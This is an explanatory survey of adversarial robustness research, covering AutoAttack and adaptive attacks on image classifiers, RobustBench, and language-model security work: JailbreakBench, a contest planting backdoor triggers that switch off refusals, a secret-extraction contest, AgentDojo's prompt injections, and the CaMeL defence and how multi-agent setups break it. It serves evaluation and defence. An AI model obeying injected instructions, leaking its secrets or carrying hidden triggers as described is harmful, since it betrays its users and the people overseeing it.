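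| Designers | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
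| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhang and Xu's defence was more than 20 points better than Madry's in the reported figures but worse under AutoAttack, so anyone who had built on it would have been misled.

The table also shows why one attack is not enough. FAB fooled Xiao and colleagues' model on no additional images, while Square Attack, the only one of the four that does not use gradients, did best. Across all the models, targeted DLR was the most reliable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

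Extra computing power does not obviously explain the drops, because AutoAttack needs about as much computation as the average original evaluation. The models were not a random sample, because Croce and Hein used those that the designers had released or would share, plus a few they retrained from published code. Some designers did not reply or could not supply a model.

AutoAttack could have overestimated one digit classifier's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. The classifier's designers had proved that this accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack found it was at most 93.96%. Most of the other models had no such proof, so AutoAttack could have overestimated their robustness by much more.

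### Why a fixed test is not enough

Xiao and colleagues' defence shows how large that margin can be. In each layer, their network keeps only the strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which signals survive, so the loss jumps abruptly and its slope at any one point is useless for guiding an attack. AutoAttack measured an accuracy under attack of 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten starting points, it alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

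Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network with the same defence, for which the designers had reported 50% robust accuracy. They saw how the loss jumped, so they averaged its slope over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image to smooth out the jumps. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. The two attacks' results are not directly comparable because the networks differ, but Tramèr and colleagues designed the second attack by looking at what this particular defence does.

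The researchers examined 13 defences from leading conferences, including this one, and broke or substantially weakened all of them. Nearly all the designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence. Designers of 12 of the 13 defences replied and confirmed the new results.

Some of the defences were detectors, which reject suspicious images, and AutoAttack cannot test these directly. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the model's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary image. It easily catches standard attacks, because PGD produces images about which the model is abnormally confident, while attacks that seek the smallest change produce images close to a decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label.

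Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that picture's. The detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Against this attack, the simpler version of the detector caught 17%, and it caught none once the attackers also averaged over the noise.

They drew an informal "no-free-lunch" rule from such cases: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no tool could fully automate the work. AutoAttack had covered four of the same defences, but it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks defeated completely.

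Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence, and Tramèr and colleagues accepted that existing attacks are a useful sanity check, so the two positions are compatible. AutoAttack can expose a weak defence, but passing it does not prove that a defence is robust. Unlike hand-made attacks, AutoAttack tests every model in the same way, which is why the RobustBench ranking could adopt it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated the choice of attacks to combine but still drew on AutoAttack's components.

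### Testing the attack itself

If every defence needs its own attack, readers need a way to judge each attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to do this, which is to modify the defended network so that adversarial examples are known to exist. The researchers keep every layer except the last. For each test image, they generate slightly altered copies, some well inside the permitted range and others at its edge, and train a new last layer to tell the two sets apart. The original image counts as "inside", so every copy at the edge is an adversarial example by construction. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

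Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the designers' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let some layers keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and allowed more rounds, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

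In the first of the two misses, the attack worked properly, but the team had aimed it away from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. On images the model already got wrong, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test could not catch this because the modified model's prediction is always correct to begin with. In the second miss, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so testers have to compare an attack's score with that of random guessing.

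Failing the test is not conclusive either, because an attack that fails can still show that a defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences failed the test, including two components of AutoAttack. When an attack fails the test, a stronger one probably exists. The test is most useful for checking claims of robustness that rest entirely on an attack finding no adversarial examples.

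### Can AI systems write the attacks?

Carlini and Tramèr argued in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks. Their objection was to fixed procedures, and an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it is automated without following a fixed procedure. They later helped measure how well such agents perform.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from published defences. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They then added 24 cleaner versions of known defences from a self-study course.

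The agent gets the defence's code, a working way to run the model and 1,000 images, and may also get the paper. It must return versions of the images altered within the permitted limit. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Unlike many tests of AI systems, this one uses a task that specialists do themselves, and a computer can check the result.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the five researchers built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the model running in a standard form, makes it possible to calculate gradients, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to many steps. Success on the tidy course exercises did not reliably predict success on real research code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke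 fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, obtained gradients for 22, made a single step work on 13 and completed 11 attacks. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the difficulty was therefore in handling old and untidy code. In some other cases, the agent did not work out how to repair a gradient that did not point in a useful direction, a problem that had also misled human designers.

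Scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly. In the paper's later conference version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still concluded that the best way to attack most defences had been for a person to write custom code. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere had AI agents devise new attack algorithms for language models. They argued that defences should now at minimum be tested against this kind of automated search, as Croce and Hein had proposed for AutoAttack in 2020.

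## What is RobustBench, and what did a shared benchmark change?

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers, all evaluated with the same test, and a library from which anyone can download most of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described the first version in *RobustBench* in October 2020 and presented a fuller one at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Of the eight authors, Andriushchenko, Debenedetti and Flammarion were at EPFL in Lausanne, and Croce and Hein were in Tübingen. The other three, Vikash Sehwag, Prateek Mittal and Mung Chiang, were at Princeton, and the project's later pages list Chiang at Purdue.

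By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and readers could rarely tell which defences worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide that Brendel and Carlini helped write, warned that the tests of most proposed defences soon proved wrong or incomplete. Earlier attempts to compare defences had flaws. The website RobustML depended on volunteers to attack each defence by hand, and too few did. Two NeurIPS contests had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences of 2017 and 2018. Another project, DEEPSEC, averaged results over many attacks, although a real attacker needs only one that works.

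RobustBench grew out of a ranking that came with AutoAttack, the automated set of four attacks from Tübingen and Lausanne. The RobustBench website cost nothing to run, storage for the models cost two dollars a month, and the tests ran on servers the research groups already had.

### The rules for entering

Each ranking has a fixed dataset and threat model. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the p = ∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the related hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a p = 2 ranking with a limit of 0.5. These limits are meant to be small enough that a person would still give the altered picture its original label. The ImageNet test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 pictures because testing all 50,000 would take too long.

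Another set of rankings measures average accuracy, without an attacker, on pictures with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as fog, at five strengths.

The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the designers' figures. For one model with a robust accuracy of 62.8%, a run took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor. Four runs with different random starting points gave almost identical results, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points.

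A model can enter only if AutoAttack is likely to measure it properly, and this led to three restrictions:

- **Usable gradients.** The model's gradients must not generally be zero. If they are, only attacks that work without gradients remain, and these are usually weaker.
- **No randomness.** The model must always treat the same image in the same way. Random noise makes gradients unreliable and blurs the definition of robust accuracy, because one altered image may fool the model on some tries and not on others.
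- **No optimisation loop.** The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Calculating gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and testers usually have to design a special loss by hand.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) supports the rule against randomness. A persistent attacker can retry until the defense's randomness happens to let an attack succeed, but an evaluator has to estimate how often that happens.

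A new entry must have a public paper, and its designers must share the trained model with the maintainers but need not release it publicly. Anyone with a stronger attack can report it through a form on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table then shows both AutoAttack's result and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted test has produced, and ranks the model by the lower figure.

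AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the three gradient-based attacks, because such a drop suggests that the model's gradients are unreliable for finding attacks. In 2021, only the defence by Xiao and colleagues triggered the warning. Square Attack with more starting points then cut that model's robust accuracy to 7.4%.

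The downloadable library, called the Model Zoo, held 89 models in 2021, and two lines of code load any of them. It also gave researchers a better way to test new attacks. They had mainly used two famous defended models, and on one of these, by Madry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. An attack's success on these models was little guide to how well it would work on others.

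### What else changes when a model becomes robust

With so many models in one format, the eight researchers could study the side effects of robust training. Most of their analysis used CIFAR-10 models designed to resist ℓ∞-bounded perturbations.

Models with higher robust accuracy were usually also more accurate on damaged photographs and on new ones from other sources. An ordinary network got 73.5% of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures right. Two larger networks with identical architectures, trained without extra images, scored 76.4% after robust training for the p = ∞ limit and 84.9% after robust training for p = 2.

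There are large exceptions to the averages. On RobustBench's project page, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report results for 1,000 pictures in the thickest fog. The ordinary network was right on 74.4% of them, while three robust ones were right on 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. On ImageNet, a robust network did worse even on average, scoring 34.6% on damaged pictures compared with 38.1% for an ordinary one.

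Robust models also gave poor estimates of their own accuracy. The team sorted each model's predictions into 15 groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) · |aᵢ − cᵢ|,

where ECE is the expected calibration error, nᵢ is the number of pictures in group i, n is the total, aᵢ is the share the model got right and cᵢ is its average confidence. If a model is 40% confident about a group of pictures and gets 80% of them right, that group's gap is 40 points. The ordinary network's error was 4%, while the robust networks averaged 21% and one reached 70%. Nearly all the robust ones were underconfident. Dividing the logits by a well-chosen constant removed much of the error but not all of it.

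Robustness varied greatly between classes and was especially low for deer. The researchers measured this inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies by their average. The ratio was lower for more robust models, so the researchers concluded that improving robustness reduces disparities. Part of the drop may come simply from dividing by a higher average. If two classes go from 40% and 60% to 60% and 80%, the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.14, although the gap between them is still 20 points. One training method, MART, produced noticeably more inequality than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of about 57%.

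Earlier research had suggested that robust training makes a model leak more about its training data. Researchers test this by guessing from the model's confidence whether a given picture was in the training set. In RobustBench's larger collection, some robust models leaked less than the ordinary one, and leakage was not strongly related to robust accuracy. It depended mostly on how much better a model did on its training pictures than on new ones. Designers can reduce that gap by other means, such as stopping training earlier.

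Finally, the team tested whether adversarial examples made for one model fooled others. Examples made for ordinary models fooled other ordinary models and robust ones, while those made for robust models fooled other robust models but transferred poorly to ordinary ones. An attacker who cannot see inside an ordinary model is therefore poorly served by crafting examples on a robust one.

### The CIFAR-10 record from 2020 to 2024

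The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the p = ∞ limit has risen by almost eight percentage points since RobustBench began. The table lists each record in RobustBench's ranking. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width as a multiple of a standard network's.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Additional training images | Network |
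|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Real | WideResNet-70-16 |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Real | WideResNet-70-16 |
| 2023 (ICML conference) | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 |
| 2023 (BMVC conference) | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic | RaWideResNet-70-16 |
| 2024 (ICML conference) | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 |

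All this progress came from one basic method, adversarial training, as designers improved the components they used with it. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best models still used versions of adversarial training, and RobustBench lists the 2024 leader as adversarially trained too.

More and better images made the biggest difference. In October 2020, a 70-16 network scored 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10's own images, and 65.87% when the same researchers added other real images. By 2023, a network of the same size scored 70.69% with synthetic images. Scores could rise even with fewer images. A smaller 28-10 network scored 63.38% with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 and 67.31% with 20 million in 2023. The title of the 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, attributes the gain to the programs that generated the images, though the training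 recipes may also have differed.

Larger networks also helped. With the same 100 million synthetic images, the 2021 researchers scored 58.50% with a small 18-layer network, 63.38% with the 28-10 network and 66.10% with the 70-16 network. The 2024 record used both a bigger network and six times as many images as the 2023 records, so we can't separate the two effects from the table.

Lausanne and Tübingen contributed the benchmark, but mostly other groups set records on it, and the network's own defences did not lead this ranking. The closest was a model that Moosavi-Dezfooli, then a postdoc at ETH, built with Rahul Rade, which ranked fifth in 2021 with 62.83%. Debenedetti's best vision transformer scored 57.58% in 2022. A 2020 model by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who were trying to make training fast, scored 43.93%.

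Designers may also have changed how they test their work. Five defences in the ranking have a robust accuracy below 10%, all from 2019 or 2020, and no later entry is below 40%. The designers of the 2020 and 2021 record models ran AutoAttack and one other attack before publishing, and their figures matched the best known ones. However, designers now choose whether to submit a model, and those whose defences fail have little reason to do so. The lack of later failures could therefore reflect better testing or fewer people reporting bad results.

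### Is it still maintained?

RobustBench was online in April 2026, but it looked dormant. Its CIFAR-10 ranking had grown from 63 entries in 2021 to 99, none dated later than 2024. PyPI's *recent updates for robustbench* lists 11 April 2025 as the date of the newest software version. An early 2026 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an index page for the project's code, listed the last change as about 11 months old.

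People were still using RobustBench. The same index page showed about 2,000 downloads in a month, and users had raised seven issues in the past year. The record may have stood since 2024 because nobody beat it, because nobody submitted a better model, or because the maintainers had stopped adding new ones. By then Croce and Andriushchenko had moved on to language models.

### Are small pixel changes worth measuring?

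Critics object that real attackers have no reason to respect a limit of 8/255. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it with a sticker.

Croce and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, and that attacks in the physical world are very different from small pixel changes. But they argue that robustness within the limit is still necessary, because a model that fails when an attacker can barely change the image will also fail when the attacker has more freedom. They add that the limit is realistic where someone can feed a digital image directly into a system, and that robust models have also been useful for other things, such as adapting a trained network to a new task.

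The argument from necessity is sound, but it makes a low score more informative than a high one. For example, models that resisted small deliberate changes did much worse than an ordinary model against fog, which is a large natural change. Although the ranking is good evidence about which training methods work under its own rules, it is weak evidence about whether a company should trust a classifier against people determined to fool it.

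### Does a fixed test invite tuning?

When designers know that their models will be tested with AutoAttack, they can build a defence, deliberately or by accident, that stops AutoAttack without making the model more robust. RobustBench addresses this with a column for stronger attacks, which by 2026 had been used to correct several misleading results.

The clearest cases are defences added to an existing robust model. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Another defence adds a block that processes those signals with a differential equation. The table compares each original model with its modified version, using figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings.

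| Addition | Dataset | Original model, best known | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the second 2023 record model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, on the 2021 record model | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

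In all four cases, the modified model looked more robust than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust under a stronger attack. Testers broke the differential-equation model partly by reusing adversarial examples made for the original model. Against MeanSparse, they used the same smooth approximation that defeats pixel rounding. Without these extra tests, a MeanSparse model would now hold the CIFAR-10 record.

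The automatic warning flagged only one of the four models, the differential-equation one, so people had to notice the problem with the MeanSparse models themselves. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that no fixed procedure can replace attacks designed for a particular defence. The ranking therefore also depends on volunteers, as RobustML did, and scores based only on AutoAttack deserve less trust if fewer people are now checking them.

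The extra attacks have barely changed the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models. An outside attack called MALT lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's score from 42.67% to 42.66%. The risk of overestimating robustness is mainly in designs that add an unusual component.

### Does excluding some defences hide them?

The three restrictions exclude entire types of defence, including those that add noise and those that adapt to each picture while classifying it. This gives researchers who want to be ranked a reason to avoid such defences, even promising ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could discourage this research, but argue that an unreliable score would be worse than none. They promised to relax the rules once someone found a reliable standard test. The project page still listed all three restrictions in 2025.

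The drawback is greatest for defences that use randomness and come with a mathematical proof. According to the project page, these are an exception to the project's suspicion of random defences. RobustBench does accept certified models that follow its rules. One of them has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered pictures.

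### Could language models have such a benchmark?

RobustBench works because the problem it measures can be stated as a formula. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that research on language models lacks this advantage. The version for the 2026 ICML conference is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". The researchers point out that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that jailbreaks and similar attacks are harder problems in three respects.

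Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker allowed to replace a whole picture of a cat could simply submit a picture of a dog, so image researchers had to limit the change. Language model inputs have no natural limit, because a developer wants the model never to give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types. In some threat models, the attacker may also retrain the model. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and getting a model to repeat harmful text does not reveal a new weakness.

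They are also harder to solve. Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts along the gradient, as pixel values can, so an attacker must swap whole pieces of it. Many automated attacks are therefore optimized for a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure", and still do worse than skilled people. This leaves designers with no reliable way to find the worst attacks and train against them. AI agents that devise new attacks, as in *Claudini*, may weaken this part of the argument.

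Language models are also harder to evaluate. RobustBench only has to check whether a label is wrong. Testers of language models often ask another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses. A model can also look safe by refusing everything, so testers have to measure its usefulness too. And companies change their models without notice, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

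One reply is that researchers may simply have moved from a toy problem to the real one, which was bound to be harder. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might even be easier in one way, because a classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a language model never needs to explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that users can split a request for dangerous knowledge into innocent-looking questions, so it is difficult to check that a model never reveals it. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see much less progress against the worst cases, which matter most if a single successful attack does serious damage.

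Their remedy is close to what RobustBench did for images. They would separate demonstrations of real weaknesses from scientific work on narrow, formal problems, where researchers can compare methods and measure progress. One such problem would be jailbreaking a model by adding only a prefix of fixed length. This restriction would be as artificial as the limit of 8/255, and most researchers have so far preferred to study attackers without such limits.

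## What have the three cities built together for language models and AI agents?

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) presented a benchmark for language models, with a set of harmful requests, a public collection of jailbreaks and a ranking of attacks and defences. It placed no limits on what attackers could type. Five of RobustBench's eight authors were among its twelve. Of those five, Sehwag was by then at Sony AI and the others were at EPFL or ETH. Tramèr was also an author, as were six researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

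Researchers in the network turned to language models quickly. In 2023, Tramèr and Javier Rando, also at ETH, published an attack that plants hidden triggers in language models. Between April and June 2024, researchers in Lausanne and Zurich published JailbreakBench, reports on two contests, and AgentDojo, a test for AI agents.

### What JailbreakBench took from RobustBench

The team built the JailbreakBench website from RobustBench's code and kept the public ranking, the open submissions and the idea of a library that lets anyone run a test in a few lines of code. RobustBench offers trained models for download, while JailbreakBench offers jailbreak prompts and the models' answers to them. Many earlier researchers had kept their prompts private, so nobody else could check their success rates.

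The test has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, in ten categories, and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the matching harmless request asks about businesses that have illegally used donations. The harmless requests expose defences that work by refusing everything. The maintainers flag any defence that refuses more than 90 of the harmless requests. This limit is lenient, since Llama 2, one of the test models, refused more than 60 with no added defence.

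The biggest change was in the definition of a successful attack. Instead of a small change δ, the attacker looks for a text P of any length for which

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where G is the harmful request, LLM(P) is the model's answer, and JUDGE decides whether the answer fulfils the request.

To choose the judge, the researchers compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A rule that searched for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time. Llama 3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, agreed 90.7% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4, so the researchers chose it. It marked 11.6% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones, so a difference of a few percentage points between two attacks' success rates may come from the judge's errors.

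JailbreakBench standardises defences but has no standard set of attacks like AutoAttack, because its designers expected each defence to need its own attacks. Their first results support that choice. Against Llama 2, three of the four attacks succeeded on 0%, 3% and 0% of requests, while the fourth, an adaptive attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, succeeded on 90%. Fixed tests can therefore overstate defences for language models too, since a developer who had tried only the first three attacks would have thought the model almost immune.

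### Two contests at SaTML 2024

Chao and colleagues had collected existing attacks. Two contests at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, instead invited outside teams to invent new ones.

ETH ran the contest on hidden triggers, and the winning EPFL team of Croce, Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked with the organisers only on the report. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests partly by having people rate its answers. The contest used Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack, in which a dishonest rater plants a secret string that switches the refusals off. The organisers tampered with a quarter of the ratings to give each of five copies of Llama 2 its own secret string (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). For each copy, the teams had to find a string that made the answers as harmful as possible.

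Another model scored the safety of the answers to 2,300 unpublished questions, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The average scores for the five copies added up to 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the planted ones. The EPFL team's strings scored −33.4, the best of 12 entries, ahead of the runner-up's −29.7. The team again relied on random search, the method behind Square Attack. In one copy, it found a string that worked better than the planted one and had nothing in common with it, so removing the planted string would not have made that copy safe.

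The top two teams narrowed their search by comparing the five copies. As Rando and colleagues point out, a developer who suspects tampering is unlikely to have several such copies, so finding a trigger in practice is probably harder than it was in the contest.

The second contest was about protecting a secret. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe the contest in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. They were mostly from ETH, Microsoft and the CISPA research centre, and included Abdelnabi, then at Microsoft, and some of the winning entrants.

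The defending teams had to stop GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 from revealing a secret string in their instructions. Each team could add instructions and two output filters, a short program and a language model. The organisers accepted the 44 of 72 defences that left the models able to answer ordinary questions. The attackers could practise on each defence with random secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts to extract the real secret.

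Attackers held 137,063 chats with the defended models. Only 4% of the chats extracted a secret, but all 44 defences failed at least once. All three winning defences used false secrets as decoys, and the best attackers learned to recognise decoys and keep asking for the real secret. Many of them had correctly guessed that other teams' defences would resemble their own. In about 15% of the successful chats, the attacker sent four or more messages, compared with 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Single-message benchmarks would miss these longer attacks.

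### AgentDojo: scoring usefulness and security separately

Unlike the attacks in the secret-keeping contest, which the user typed, a prompt injection comes from someone else whose text the agent reads. It can work because the agent's language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments in which agents can make such mistakes harmlessly. Each has its own tools, such as functions for reading a calendar or paying a bill. In a typical test, the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day, and the attacker plants text instructing the agent to send a security code to a stranger. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and the last column gives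 the resulting number of security tests.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a program inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, which emails the agent sent. The team avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. AgentDojo reports three figures:

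- **Benign utility** is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

A single combined score would hide the trade-off between attack success rate and benign utility. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible, but also a benign utility of 0%.

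In 2024, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. A simple injection that addressed the user and the model by the right names succeeded in 47.7% of the tests against OpenAI's GPT-4o. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not complete the attacker's task either.

One of the most effective defences was a tool filter. The agent picks the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise some emails, for example, can't send any. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the tests.

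AgentDojo's original attacks have since become too easy to resist. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a later version with 949 security tests, which they adapted for teams of agents. None of the attacks worked against GPT-5.5, even with no added defence. The researchers warn that this doesn't show immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model in a large trial. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks, is harder. A model that Meta had trained to ignore injected instructions completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, where attacks succeeded more than four times as often. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add stronger attacks, and a good score without them is now weak evidence of security.

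### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL takes the idea behind the tool filter much further. Debenedetti, Tramèr and researchers at Google presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It limits what can happen once somebody has fooled the language model, rather than making the model harder to fool.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) do not expect general-purpose agents built on today's language models to offer reliable security guarantees, since even image classifiers remain vulnerable. They instead recommend designing agents so that untrusted material, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They cite CaMeL as an agent that does this by writing a program.

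Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a project report to a client, using the address in the meeting notes. Other people can edit the notes, so they are untrusted. CaMeL passes the request to a "privileged" model, which never sees the notes. From the request and a description of the available tools, this model writes a program along these lines:

    notes = read_file("meeting notes")
    address = quarantined_model("Find the client's address", notes)
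    report = read_file("project report")
    send_email(address, report)

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. At the second line, it gives the notes to a "quarantined" model, which can process text but can't use tools. The interpreter stores the answer under the name "address" without showing it to the privileged model.

Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow this instruction, but it can't send anything, and the program that the privileged model has already written has no line that reads passwords. If a program contains branches, such as "if the notes give no address, ask the user", the notes can influence which branch the interpreter takes but can't add a new one.

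The attacker could instead replace the client's address with another. The program would then run as planned but send the report to the wrong person. CaMeL has a second mechanism to prevent this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks the labels against a security policy (a rule written in code) and allows or blocks the action. In this case, a policy could forbid sending the report to anyone without permission to read it.

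The fixed plan holds however persuasive the injected text is, but the labels are only as good as the policies somebody has written. Neither protection ensures that the agent's output is true. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the attacker could still have corrupted the summary, and CaMeL would have delivered it.

The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that each ran CaMeL: one read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. A sentence planted in the database became a command, and the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

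The researchers proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data loses the single-agent guarantee. Their fix is to have agents pass data to one another through a separate channel from instructions. On the 949 tests, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channel.

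### What does CaMeL cost?

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL causes an agent to fail vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran this test and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so a more careful set-up might complete more than 29.

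Peters-Gill and colleagues were extending CaMeL, so they had less reason to want it to perform poorly. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These agents ran without security policies, so the fixed plan alone caused the drop.

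Planning this way lowers performance because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing what the tools return. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and then decide what to do with it. CaMeL's planner needs the output's format in advance, such as whether the calendar tool will return a list, a table or a paragraph, so the researchers had to add this information to every tool's description. Better models write better programs, which may be why the strongest two lost less performance. But no planner can handle a request like "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the plan would have to come from the email.

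### Skill-Inject: when the untrusted text is meant to be obeyed

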